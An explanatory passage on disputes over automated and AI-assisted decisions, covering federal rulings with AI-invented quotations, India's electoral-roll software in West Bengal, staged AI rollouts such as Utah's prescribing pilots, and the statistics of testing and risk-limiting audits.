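A court ruling also decides one case at a time, but the loser usually has a lawyer who reads it line by line. In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings in unrelated cases after litigants pointed out errors, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. MeriTalk reports that Henry Wingate had stopped Mississippi from enforcing a law that restricted diversity programs in public schools and universities, and that Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had ruled in a securities case about a biopharmaceutical company. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that the orders misquoted state law, referred to people who did not appear in the case and attributed fake quotations to defendants.

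The cause became public after three months. An August news story, cited in a footnote to *Grassley to the Honorable Julien Xavier Neals*, reported that the Mississippi judge had declined to explain what had gone wrong. Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, then asked both judges whether they or their staff had used AI. In letters released on 23 October, both said that their staff had. An intern in Neals's office had done legal research with ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit AI Use After Rulings Are Flagged* (2025), and Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool. Reuters' *2 federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that neither order had gone through the judge's usual review and that both judges have since changed how they check rulings.

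A judge can sign an order containing invented material even if the court itself does not use AI. In June 2025 an appeals court in Georgia threw out a divorce order that relied on two cases that did not exist. One side's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the trial judge had signed it.

A ruling has to give the loser reasons, and a made-up quotation is a good sign that nobody with authority checked them. The outcome may still be right, since a judge could replace the quotation with a real one and reach the same result. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley points out that in a case assigned to one of the two judges, a magistrate judge had publicly criticized a lawyer for using AI in a brief. A losing party could fairly ask why the court should be treated more gently than the lawyers who appear before it.

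Grassley also asked the judges to put the original orders back on the public docket, where anyone could compare them with the corrected versions. Invented quotations are among the easiest AI errors to catch, since a lawyer can check one in minutes. A draft that omits an important precedent or slightly misstates the evidence would look much like an ordinary bad ruling. People without lawyers would probably miss even the fake quotations, so the known cases may be a small part of the total.

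### India's electoral roll

In India, software flagged millions of voters shortly before an election, so disputes over individual cases were also part of the dispute over who would win. The Election Commission of India began a Special Intensive Revision in 2025 to remove dead, duplicate and absent voters from the rolls. The dispute was most bitter in the state of West Bengal, which was due to vote on 23 and 29 April 2026.

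Voters did not have to produce documents if they could trace themselves or a relative to the 2002 roll. The commission digitized the old paper lists, and software compared them with voters' new forms and flagged what the commission called "logical discrepancies". The Reporters' Collective's *ECI's software branded 3.66 crore voters as suspects* lists the triggers, which included mismatched names, more than six voters linked to one ancestor, an age gap of less than 15 or more than 45 years between parent and child, and a grandparent less than 40 years older than the voter.

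BBC News' *Political turmoil in Indian border state as nine million lose voting rights* (2026) calls the process "AI-driven", but the triggers are simple rules that ordinary software could apply. AI may well have been used to read the scanned lists, translate Bengali names into English and match the spellings. The Reporters' Collective found no published records or protocols that would show whether it was.

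At a hearing in February 2026, Justice Joymalya Bagchi of India's Supreme Court called the Election Commission's software tools "very restrictive" and complained that voters were getting notices because the common middle name Kumar was missing, according to LiveLaw's *Justice Bagchi Expresses Reservations About ECI Software*. These were spoken remarks, and the court's written orders of 20 February and 13 April do not mention AI. The Star's *India voter register deletions spark outrage over AI use and poll fairness* (2026) goes further than the court record when it reports that the Supreme Court criticized opaque AI software.

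The commission had reason to expect false alarms. It had earlier told the court that software for finding duplicate voters gave variable results and flagged many entries that were not duplicates. National Herald's *Election Commission makes rare admission of technical glitch in West Bengal* reports that the commission also admitted a "system error" in converting West Bengal's 2002 roll, which had broken the links between some voters and their old entries. The system had already sent those voters automatic notices to attend hearings.

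By January the software had placed about 13.6 million people in the "logical discrepancy" category, according to SCC Online's *West Bengal SIR*. The commission argued in its defense that a flag led only to a notice, after which an official would look at the voter's documents. The Reporters' Collective's *ECI misled the SC on SIR in West Bengal* disputes how much those officials decided, reporting that each had to sign off on tens of thousands of notices within two weeks. The Supreme Court ordered the commission to display the names, accept documents through representatives and give everyone affected a hearing.

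The state government, run by the Trinamool Congress party, and the commission then disagreed over the rank of the officials who would decide the cases in the human review. In its order of 20 February 2026 in *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India*, the Supreme Court of India described a "trust deficit" between the two and, with both sides' agreement, handed the pending cases to judicial officers.

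Judges were more neutral but had very little time. The 250 judges first assigned would have needed 80 days to get through 8 million cases, according to Verdictum's *Supreme Court Modifies Its Order In West Bengal SIR Matter* (2026). That is 400 cases per judge per day. The court then assigned more, and the Supreme Court of India's *Supreme Court order regarding S.I.R. Hearing in the tribunal* (2026) records that more than 700 officers were working by March. They decided over 6 million objections in about six weeks. Each officer therefore decided roughly 200 a day, which allows three minutes per case in a ten-hour day.

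The officers restored about 3.2 million voters and rejected 2.7 million. One of those rejected was Faridul Islam, a fashion designer in Kolkata, who told The Straits Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that the roll had his first name as "Fa. Ridul". The commission had removed about six million other names as dead or absent voters, so the roll lost about nine million in all.

Tribunals of retired judges could hear appeals, but they were not due to start work until 13 April, ten days before the first day of voting. By then people had filed over 3.4 million appeals, some of them objections to voters who had stayed on the roll. The court ruled that day, in a further order in *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India* (2026), that a pending appeal did not entitle anyone to vote. If it did, the judges reasoned, objectors could equally demand that voters still on the roll lose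 their votes while appeals against them were pending. That is a fair point about consistency, but the officers may have wrongly excluded far more people than they wrongly included.

The early appeals suggest that some voters may have been wrongly excluded. Chatterjee, in *Only 2% of 38 lakh appeals against exclusion decided so far* (a lakh is 100,000), reports that by 7 August the tribunals had put or kept 75,443 people on the roll, 91% of those decided, and excluded 7,339. These cases are not a random sample, since people with the best documents may have been heard first. The 91% may also include failed objections to people already on the roll, because excluded voters had filed only 2.2 million of the 3.8 million appeals, according to Jain (2026), in *Of 38 Lakh Appeals, 22 Lakh Filed By Excluded Voters*. The rate therefore can't be applied to all 2.7 million exclusions.

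By 21 September, the tribunals had decided 126,194 appeals and 3.7 million were pending, according to Hindustan Times' *In Bengal, voters await their fate* (2026). At the pace of the preceding six weeks, the tribunals would need about ten years to finish. In November the Supreme Court told them to hear deleted voters' appeals first (Bakshi, 2026, *Defer Appeals Against Inclusions, Prioritise Appeals Filed By Deleted Voters*). It also ordered more tribunals (Free Press Journal, *Supreme Court Directs EC To Increase Tribunals, Prioritise Voter Deletion Appeals*).

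The election result was harder to revisit. In April the court had remarked that it could not interfere unless a winning margin was smaller than the number of voters excluded (Roy, 2026, *Can't Interfere with Poll Results*). In August Trinamool's side argued that margins were that small in some seats won by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India nationally. The judges asked whether they could order new elections at all (Jain, 2026, *'Can We Direct Fresh Elections?'*). The commission answered that it was wrong to blame the deletions for Trinamool's loss of 31 seats, and that Trinamool had also won 21 seats by less than the number of voters deleted (Jain, 2026, *Wrong To Say SIR Adjudicated Deletions Led To Trinamool Loss*).

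Neither argument settles much. West Bengal has 294 seats, so the 2.7 million exclusions average about 9,200 per seat, and many margins would be smaller than that whether or not the exclusions changed anything. But the commission's 21 seats are a weak rebuttal. Party figures that the BBC cites suggest that about 65% of the 2.7 million were Muslims, who make up 27% of the state's population and have tended to vote for Trinamool. If most of the missing votes would have gone to Trinamool, it won those 21 seats in spite of the deletions, and the seats it lost are still in question. (The commission and the BJP deny that the revision was meant to help the BJP.)

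In May the Supreme Court upheld the legality of the commission's roll revisions in a case that began in Bihar, another state (News On AIR, *Supreme Court upholds legality of ECI's Special Intensive Revision of electoral rolls*, 2026). The ruling did not settle whether individual voters had been wrongly removed, which can happen even in a lawful revision. "The system can't be trusted anymore," Hasnara Khatun told the BBC before the election, in which five of the seven members of her family had lost the right to vote.

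### A ballot check close to the margin

Where American election offices use software to check the signatures on mail ballots, staff review the envelopes it flags. In many states, voters whose signatures still fail can confirm their identity before a deadline. The survey respondents trusted software and manual checks about equally, but they had no close race at stake.

In a hypothetical election, a county receives 99,700 valid mail ballots, and its software wrongly flags 2% of them, or 1,994. Staff clear 90% of those, which leaves 199. Half of the voters who cast them correct the problem in time, so the county rejects about 100 valid ballots. The winner's margin is 150 votes, so the runner-up would still have lost even if all 100 rejected ballots were for her.

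The table shows how that conclusion depends on each step, again with illustrative numbers.

| Valid ballots the software flags | Share staff clear | Share of remaining voters who correct the problem | Valid ballots rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 50% | 100 |
| 2% | 80% | 50% | 199 |
| 2% | 90% | None | 199 |
| 1% | 50% | 50% | 249 |

The software is as accurate in the second and third rows as in the first, but the number of rejected ballots now exceeds the margin. In the last row, it makes half as many mistakes, but the county still rejects two and a half times as many valid ballots because staff trust the flags too much. The supplier could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy on valid signatures even if the county lost in court.

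Wrongly rejected ballots can outnumber the winning margin without having changed the result. With 199 valid ballots rejected, the runner-up would need at least 175 of them to overtake the winner. That is very unlikely unless the rejected ballots came mostly from her supporters, so her lawyers would look for evidence of this. They would ask who reviewed the signatures, whether both parties could watch, whether every office applied the same standard, and how long voters had to respond.

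They could also attack a lenient review. Suppose the county also received 300 invalid ballots, and the software flagged all of them. If staff hurried and cleared every envelope, they would reject no valid ballots but would count 300 invalid ones, twice the margin. The software's test results cannot show whether staff could tell good signatures from bad, so the county needs separate evidence that they could.

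### Where elections are a poor guide

Independent records matter as much here as in an election. Lawyers could look up the judges' quotations, and Michigan could reexamine its accusations. England's students had no exam papers to re-mark, just as Berkeley's voters had no records to recount after Alameda County's machines lost their data.

With AI, the institution also has to preserve the system as it was when it made the decision. The Reporters' Collective found that the Indian commission kept changing its software during the revision in at least one state. An investigator who ran the final version on an old case could get a different answer and learn little about why the voter received a notice. Ordinary software can change too, but an AI model may give different answers even without an update, so a stored copy of the program may not be enough to reproduce the original result.

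The margin test does not work well for benefits decisions. In New South Wales, council results stood where the missing votes would almost certainly not have changed who won, but a benefits office that wrongly refuses 40 of 10,000 claims can never say the errors were too few to matter, because each one decided somebody's income. However, the office can correct those 40 refusals without reopening the 8,000 claims it granted, while the judge in New South Wales had to remove councillors who had won easily.

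Correcting individual decisions is less disruptive than rerunning an election, but it can take far longer. Kenya's court gave officials 60 days to rerun a presidential election. West Bengal's tribunals, working through appeals one by one, had cleared only about 3% of them five months after opening.

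## Introducing AI in stages

India's election commission ran its matching software on West Bengal's whole voter roll only months before an election. An institution that introduces a system in stages can look for faults while they affect few people and there is still time to fix them. The system does a little more at each stage, and it moves to the next stage only if it meets a condition the institution set beforehand.

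Suppose the benefits office has bought its AI but not yet switched it on. A cautious office might go through these stages.

| Stage | What must be true to pass | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis and named owner | The law permits the use, and one official has the power to stop it | Waiting for a legislature or regulator |
| Tests on past cases | The error rate is below a limit set in advance, overall and in each large group of claimants | Staff time to decide the cases afresh |
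| Parallel running | The same holds for current claims, and staff can explain the disagreements | Two processes to pay for, while the old one keeps making errors |
| Low-stakes pilot | The office has found and reversed errors in real decisions | Easy cases may reveal little about hard ones |
| Human sign-off | Reviewers catch most of the errors that managers plant among the claims | Slower decisions, and reviewers may stop checking |
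| Wider use | Errors stay below the limit as volume grows, and staff can still take over | A fault can now reach everyone |

The case for this sequence rests on reasoning and a few partial examples, because institutions rarely introduce the same system quickly in one place and slowly in another.

### Permission and a person in charge

In 1982 India's election commission tried electronic voting machines at 50 polling stations in the Kerala constituency of Parur. Sivan Pillai won the seat by 123 votes, and the runner-up, A. C. Jose, went to court. Jose did not have to show that the machines had miscounted any votes, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the law at the time allowed only paper ballots. The court ordered a new vote at the 50 stations, and Jose won the seat.

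A missing legal basis is often easier to prove than a technical fault, and it can overturn correct decisions. Arkansas had to stop using its home-care algorithm because it had not given the public proper notice. The named owner matters because somebody needs the authority to switch the system off as soon as it fails.

Changing the law can take years, though. India's parliament did not authorize voting machines until 1989. Utah has a faster method. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and an industry's regulator can temporarily suspend particular rules for one company. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) covers Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments. The agreement lasts 12 months, makes the company responsible for monitoring, and forbids it from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. The company can change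 its plan only if all parties sign.

The shortcut leaves federal law in place. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), points out that a state can waive only its own rules, and asks whether the system needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration. The agency had signaled that it did not plan to intervene in an earlier Utah pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That may satisfy a company, but a regulator's decision not to intervene would not have saved the Parur result, because it was the losing candidate who sued.

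### What a clean test proves

The office could next run the AI on last year's 10,000 claims, which harms nobody and may take only days. It can't simply compare the AI's answers with the caseworkers' decisions, because the caseworkers wrongly refused 100 people, and an AI that matched them perfectly would refuse the same 100. Experienced staff have to decide a sample of the claims again without seeing the AI's answers or the original decisions. Even then, the AI may do better on the test than on new claims, especially if the supplier trained it on the same files.

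The results also prove less than people tend to expect. Suppose the AI has the same probability p of getting each claim wrong, independently of the others. The chance that it gets n claims right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p and falls to about 5% when pn is 3. So if the true error rate were above 3/n, a test of n claims would turn up at least one error more than 95% of the time.

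| Claims tested, with no errors | Error rates ruled out (95% confidence) | Wrong decisions still possible in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | Above 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% | 100 |

A supplier whose system has handled 3,000 cases without a mistake has a good record, but a national agency that used the system to decide a million claims a year could still make 1,000 mistakes annually.

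Demanding a perfect score would often be a mistake too. The benefits office mainly needs to know whether its AI beats the caseworkers, who wrongly refuse 1% of all claimants. About 300 claims without a wrong refusal would show that it does, but an AI with a true error rate of 0.4% would pass this test only about 30% of the time. A larger test that tolerates some errors is fairer. On average, the same AI would wrongly refuse 12 of 3,000 claims, and if the office found exactly 12, it could rule out rates above about 0.65%.

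Correlated errors make all these limits too optimistic. Suppose the 3,000 claims come from workers at 30 employers, 100 from each, and the AI either reads an employer's payslips correctly or misreads every one. The office has then run only 30 independent trials. Even if it finds no errors, the AI could still be misreading the payslips of up to about 10% of employers.

Most cases will be less extreme. Statisticians often allow for such grouping by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group. With groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 claims provide about as much information as 275 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Testing more claims from the same employers would help little, so the office should test claims from more employers instead.

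The arithmetic also holds only if the checkers recognize every error. If they notice half, finding no errors in 3,000 claims rules out only error rates above 0.2%.

### Setting the pass mark

An election office can set its error limit by looking up the margins of past contests and choosing the closest result it wants to be able to defend. The hypothetical county has 99,700 valid mail ballots and a winning margin of 150, so it must wrongly reject fewer than 150 ballots, or 0.15%, for the result to be safe even if all of them were for the runner-up. Showing this would take about 2,000 independent cases without an error. If the fault instead gave votes to the wrong candidate, each error would change the margin by two, and the county would need about 4,000 cases. The test has to include the staff review and the voters' chance to correct problems, because the margin depends on how many ballots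 the county finally rejects.

For a margin of ten votes, the county would need about 30,000 clean cases. In Kempsey, New South Wales, the smallest gap in the count was one vote. Testing beforehand can't settle such close contests, so the county also needs evidence from the election itself, such as a hand count of paper ballots. It could announce in advance the margin below which it will always count by hand.

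The benefits office has no margin to use, but it could require the AI to have a lower error rate than its caseworkers and to make no more errors than the office can correct quickly. An office that can hear 500 appeals a year is not ready for a system likely to lead to 2,000, even if that system is more accurate than its staff.

Either office should publish its limit before the test. If the benefits office announces a limit of 0.5% after finding an error rate of 0.4%, a refused claimant may suspect that it would have announced 1% after finding 0.9%.

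### The cost of waiting

In parallel running, the AI and the caseworkers process the same current claims, but claimants receive only the caseworkers' decisions. The caseworkers must not see the AI's answers before deciding, because they might follow them. Staff then investigate the cases where the two disagree. This can reveal problems that tests on old files could not, such as errors caused by a new payslip format, but it will miss errors that the AI and the caseworkers share.

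Caseworkers still decide cases during parallel running, and by the office's figures they wrongly refuse 60 more people a year than the AI would, so a year's delay means 60 extra wrongful refusals. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the AI has a hidden fault that would cause 1,000 wrongful refusals before anyone noticed, and parallel running would expose it, the year prevents 100 wrongful refusals on average and is worth the delay. If the chance is one in 50, it prevents only 20, and the office should look for a shorter trial.

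The office can also reduce the harm caused by waiting. When the AI and the caseworker disagree, a second caseworker could reread the claim before the office sends the letter. That would probably catch many of the old process's mistakes while people still make every decision.

A newspaper is much more likely to report 40 errors by a new AI than 100 routine errors by caseworkers, so a manager who fears publicity will tend to wait too long to introduce it.

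### Prescriptions in Utah

A pilot can show how people behave once the AI's output counts, which parallel running can't. Pilots are safest where errors do little harm and can be reversed. Nolla Health's pilot in Utah, which began in the fall of 2026, is a good example. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that it covers adults with non-severe acne, offers only topical treatments, and limits the AI to preapproved options.

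For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval and a physician reviews them daily. In the last stage, a physician checks a weekly sample.

If the AI makes no harmful errors with the first 100 patients, the state can rule out only error rates above 3%. Even 500 patients without a harmful error would rule out only rates above 0.6%. That may be enough evidence for a cream that a patient can stop using, but far too little for a drug whose side effects could kill. The company says clinicians agree with the AI's recommendations more than 96% of the time. At exactly 96%, clinicians would disagree with the AI in about four of the first 100 cases, so whether it passes the stage depends on how serious the reviewers judge those disagreements to be.

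An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including some for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Accounts of its first threshold differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, reports a requirement of 250 renewals in each class of drug. The second rule is much stricter. Under the first, 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would average little more than one per drug, so a fault affecting a single drug could easily escape notice.

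In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot immediately. The state refused the next day, noting in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal. That was a good answer, and the state could not have given it in a later phase. The state also promised to involve the board more in vetting and oversight, but this would have been more useful before the launch. For the acne pilot, the company did work with the board beforehand.

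About three months into the renewal pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had left measuring most of them for later phases. It therefore could not yet tell how much patients were losing through the slow introduction. Bressman (2026) granted in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that the pilot may seem a modest step with potential benefits, but called the state's regulatory approach flawed and urged wariness.

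Prescribing is not much like a contested public decision. An acne patient has no opponent who gains from an error, and she can see a doctor if the AI turns her away, while someone refused benefits has no other office to apply to. The argument between the state and its medical board is a closer parallel because it was about who has the right to decide.

Physician approval is a weak safeguard when the physician isn't paying attention. Utah officials have drafted a law for 2027 that defines meaningful review. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a licensed provider would have to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. This would rule out bulk approval, but a tired reviewer could still open each file and agree with everything.

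The benefits office could measure how carefully caseworkers review the AI's decisions by planting wrong refusals among the claims. If caseworkers catch nine in ten, their review cuts the AI's error rate from 0.4% to 0.04%. If they catch one in ten, the rate is still 0.36%, and their signature gives claimants very little protection. Letting caseworkers adjust the AI's output might make them more willing to use it, but the office would still have to test whether they correct the right cases.

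### Albania's pilot came too late

Albania tried electronic voting in its parliamentary election of 25 April 2021, at 32 of its 5,199 voting centers. The machines were offline, each printed a paper slip that the voter could check, and every center had paper ballots in reserve. These features were sensible, but the timing was poor. ODIHR's *Republic of Albania Parliamentary Elections 25 April 2021* (2021), a report by the election observers of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, found that officials finished buying the equipment a month before the vote, configured the software a week before, and held a limited test three days before. Nobody audited the system independently, because the law did not require it.

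The electronic ballot also changed late. In early April, 547 voters attended a public demonstration of machines that displayed candidates' names. After a dispute over the paper ballot, officials removed the names from that ballot and changed the electronic one to match. On election day, the screen differed from the one demonstrated, and the observers saw that voters needed a lot of guidance.

The pilot took place three days before the vote, too late to fix a serious fault. If it had revealed one, officials could only have abandoned the machines or used them anyway. Parties and outside experts also had no time to examine the system, so their silence beforehand was not a sign of approval.

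The same election introduced electronic voter identification at every center without a pilot. Officials publicly tested 3% of the devices nine days before the vote. On election day, hardware defects delayed voting or prevented use of the devices at about 80 centers. Eighty-six centers went back to paper voter lists, mainly because technical operators had resigned at the last minute. ODIHR still judged the election generally well organized, and the largest parties supported the devices. ODIHR's criticism is good evidence that the schedule prevented scrutiny, but it does not show that voters rejected the result.

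These problems are a reason to freeze a system before its decisions start to count. Test results apply only to the version tested. If the supplier updates the model a week before an election, officials can infer much less from the 3,000 clean cases about the system voters will encounter. With AI, the freeze has to cover the model, its instructions, the score at which it flags a case, and any automatic updates from the supplier. The freeze also needs to last until the deadline for disputes has passed.

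No single freeze length suits every system. An office can work backwards from the decision date, allowing time to repeat the tests, let outsiders examine the system, train staff and return to the old process if necessary. During a freeze, officials may discover a security flaw and be unable to fix it, so they need an exception for urgent repairs, with both sides watching and a fresh test afterwards. They also have to make sure a repair reaches every machine. In Westchester County, scanners failed because all but one municipality had missed an update.

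### Voting machines and strike zones

After the Parur case and the change in the law, India's election commission tried voting machines again in a few state constituencies in 1998 and used them nationwide in the 2004 parliamentary election. It later added, also in stages, printers that show each voter a paper slip, and had them at polling stations across the country by 2019. McDermott and colleagues note that courts in India allowed time for changes to election technology, while those in Kenya and Malawi gave officials little time before a new vote. Brazil moved faster, using machines in its larger cities in 1996 and everywhere by 2000.

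These introductions are the closest match to a contested decision, and they did not end the disputes. In 2024 India's Supreme Court rejected a demand to check every paper slip against the machines' totals. In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro lost the 2022 runoff by less than two percentage points, and his party asked the electoral court to annul the votes from older machines. The court refused and fined the party's coalition. Brazil had used such machines for 26 years by then, but a long record in past elections doesn't give someone who has just lost the evidence they want about the latest one. Brazil's machines also kept no paper ballots to recount.

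Baseball had less trouble with automated calls. In 2026 the American major leagues introduced an automated strike zone after years of tests in the minor leagues (Passan, 2026, *MLB 2026*). An umpire still calls each pitch a ball or a strike, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call, and a camera system then decides. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

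Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) counts 4,452 challenges, of which 53% succeeded. Catchers won 59% of theirs and pitchers 35%. Players choose which calls to challenge, so these rates overstate how often umpires are wrong. Three weeks into the season, players had challenged 2.6% of ball and strike calls and won 54% of those challenges, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*, so the system had overturned about 1.4% of all ball and strike calls. CBS Sports already described the system as routine. In July the league's commissioner called it successful (Newsday (2026)), though he has a stake in its success.

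A disputed pitch resembles a contested decision because the losing side has a motive and a means to object. But the players get an answer in seconds, before the next pitch, and both teams can expect to gain from the system over a season. Baseball also uses the machine to check a person's decision, whereas a refused claimant at the benefits office needs a person to correct the machine's. Fans who like seeing an umpire's mistakes corrected by a camera might feel differently if the camera made the calls and the umpire had to correct them. The office also couldn't copy baseball's limit of two failed challenges, since a claimant who has lost twice may be right the third time.

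### Acceptance without capacity

An institution that introduces AI carefully enough to win people over may still fail to get the work done. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (Ray, 2026) explores this possibility by simulating a funding agency that people see as politically directed. Scientists in the model can review proposals as usual, refuse to review, flood the agency with their own proposals, or both refuse and flood. The agency uses AI to review the proposals its human reviewers can't. Members of the public accept the AI, reject it or sue. Each person tends to copy others whose choices are working better.

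Ray ran the main version 100 times from the same starting point, with 400 scientists and 400 members of the public. In 38 runs the agency's legitimacy recovered completely, and in 62 it collapsed. The backlog remained in all 100. Scientists submitted more proposals until the agency had 2.5 times the normal number, while people and AI together could handle only about 1.6 times the normal number.

In a version of Ray's simulation without random variation, legitimacy collapsed under the standard settings. It recovered when Ray roughly doubled the speed at which public acceptance rebuilt the AI's legitimacy, which might correspond to introducing the AI with consultation and explanation. It also recovered when 7% of scientists resisted at the start instead of 20%. Neither change reduced the final backlog. In runs with random variation, chance events in the first few hundred steps decided which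 way legitimacy went, and no run later switched. This fits the case for starting carefully, although the experiments on people have not settled whether early errors do more damage than late ones.

The simulation shows what follows from Ray's equations and is not evidence about how people behave. Ray did not fit the model to data from any real agency. Another common way of simulating the same populations gave very different results. About half the agencies recovered fully, and about one in six were processing proposals after losing their legitimacy. The backlog also depends on how much work the AI can do, and Ray acknowledges that a more capable AI would clear it.

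The 100 runs are independent, so the 3/n rule applies to them better than it does to benefit claims. No agency cleared its backlog in any run, which rules out a rate above about 3% (Ray's slightly stricter method gives 3.6%). But that limit applies only to the model, and a real agency could do much better or worse. Before it expands its AI, the benefits office can still check separately whether refused claimants accept their decisions and whether the queue is getting shorter.

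## Keeping manual records and a manual process that can take over

Introducing AI in stages makes a serious failure less likely but not impossible, so the benefits office also has to plan what it will do if its AI stops working or starts wrongly refusing people. When officials say they have a fallback, they may mean a record that lets people check an outcome without the system, such as paper ballots or payslips; a process that can do the system's work; or a person who can overrule the system in a single case. Here, "manual fallback" means only the process.

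| Failure | Record | Replacement process | Person who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Preserves the cases still waiting | Does the work | Has no output to overrule |
| Wrong output in one case | Proves the error | Rarely needed | Corrects the error |
| Output nobody can check | Would have made a check possible | Can decide afresh only if evidence survives | Has to guess |
| Hidden errors | Lets an audit find them | Takes over during repairs | Finds them only by looking |

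The record matters most, because an institution can hire people after a failure but can't recreate lost evidence. Basel-Stadt had officials who could count votes, but they couldn't read the votes once the USB sticks failed.

Repairing a failed system can destroy evidence. McDermott and colleagues report that when observers from the Organization of American States examined the Honduran results system that crashed in 2017, they found that nobody had preserved the forensic evidence and that installing software on new servers had altered some of it. The observers could carry out only a limited audit, although they learned that unknown people had entered 464 results forms by a non-standard method. An office should therefore copy a failed system before anyone restarts it.

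Building a replacement process takes time. McDermott and colleagues also describe a court case over paperless voting machines in the US state of Georgia. The court let the state use the machines one last time in 2019, because the state could not replace them before the next election, then banned them. It also ordered a printed voter list for every precinct and contingency plans that included audits.

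### Software independence and the case file

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, and Rivest (2008), in a paper of the same title, call a voting system software-independent if any change that a software fault makes to the result can be detected, even if the fault itself is never noticed. Officials then don't have to prove that their software is perfect, which nobody can do for a large program. A scanner that miscounts paper ballots meets the standard because a hand count would expose the error. Specialists call a system strongly software-independent if officials can also recover the right result without repeating the election.

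An AI's decision could meet a similar standard if the case file took the place of the ballot. A caseworker who has never seen the AI's answer should be able to reach a decision by applying the entitlement rules to the file. Because the file holds the original documents, the caseworker can read a payslip correctly even if the AI misread it.

Manual review works only if the AI did not produce the file. Suppose the AI interviews claimants by telephone and stores a summary of each call. If it mishears "I left that job in May" as "I have that job in May", the caseworker will treat the mistake as evidence and agree with the refusal. The office would have to keep the recording as well. It would also have to keep the documents the AI classified as irrelevant, since a reviewer who sees only what the AI selected can't tell what it missed.

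A printed ballot is good evidence only if the voter checked it. The office could let claimants check the facts the AI relied on, such as an employer's name and monthly wages, by listing them in each refusal letter. A claimant who never worked for that employer would notice the error at once. Claimants can also check their files later because the files have names on them, whereas voters can't find their own secret ballots again. But a claimant whom the AI wrongly paid has little reason to report it, so the office has to check those cases itself.

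The comparison with ballots is also limited, because two people reading a clearly marked ballot will nearly always agree, while two caseworkers may disagree about whether someone is fit for work. The file can then show what information the AI was given without settling whether the decision was right. England's exam grades were an extreme case, because nobody could work out from any document what a pupil would have scored.

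### Confirming a winner with 240 ballots

Software independence makes a wrong outcome detectable, but someone still has to check for one. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes how officials can do this by checking randomly chosen ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that a full hand count would confirm the winner. The most efficient version compares individual ballots with the machine's reading of each.

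1. Officials list how many ballots each box holds, without relying on the machines' totals.
2. They lock the machine's reading of every ballot, so that nobody can change it after learning which ballots will be checked.
3. They set a risk limit, for example 10%. If the reported winner is wrong, the audit must then have at least a 90% chance of leading to a full hand count.
4. They draw ballots at random, often using dice that they roll in public.
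5. People from both parties read each ballot and compare it with the machine's reading.
6. If the evidence is strong enough, they stop. Otherwise they draw more ballots, and if necessary count them all. A full count replaces the reported result.

If the reported winner is wrong, an audit with a 10% risk limit has at most a 10% chance of missing the error. This is different from the chance that the reported winner is wrong. Under Stark's (2023) definition, the audit must also never change a correct outcome.

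The sample can be small because it takes many misread ballots to produce a wrong winner. Suppose the reported margin is 2% of the ballots cast. A machine that records a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner inflates the margin by two votes, so if the loser really won, at least 1% of the ballots must contain such an error. Less serious errors, such as recording the loser's vote as blank, would have to be even more common. The chance that n randomly drawn ballots contain no errors is at most 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 10% at about 230 ballots. A common method allows for a few discrepancies and needs slightly more, about 4.8 divided by the margin, or 240 ballots.

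| Margin in a county with 100,000 ballots | Ballots to check if all of them match |
|---|---|
| 10,000 votes (10%) | 48 |
| 2,000 votes (2%) | 240 |
| 500 votes (0.5%) | 960 |
| 150 votes (0.15%) | 3,200 |
| 10 votes (0.01%) | 48,000 |

With a margin of ten votes, officials might as well count every ballot. Otherwise, the number of ballots cast barely affects the sample size, so a 2% margin among ten million ballots would also require a sample of about 240. Discrepancies make the audit longer. At a 2% margin, finding one vote for the loser that the machine had recorded as blank would add about 70 ballots to the sample, and finding one that it had given to the winner would add about 340.

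Many places can't match individual ballots to machine readings, so their audits take far more work. Stark reports that Georgia's 2022 audit tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards, and calculates that a newer method would have needed about 1,300.

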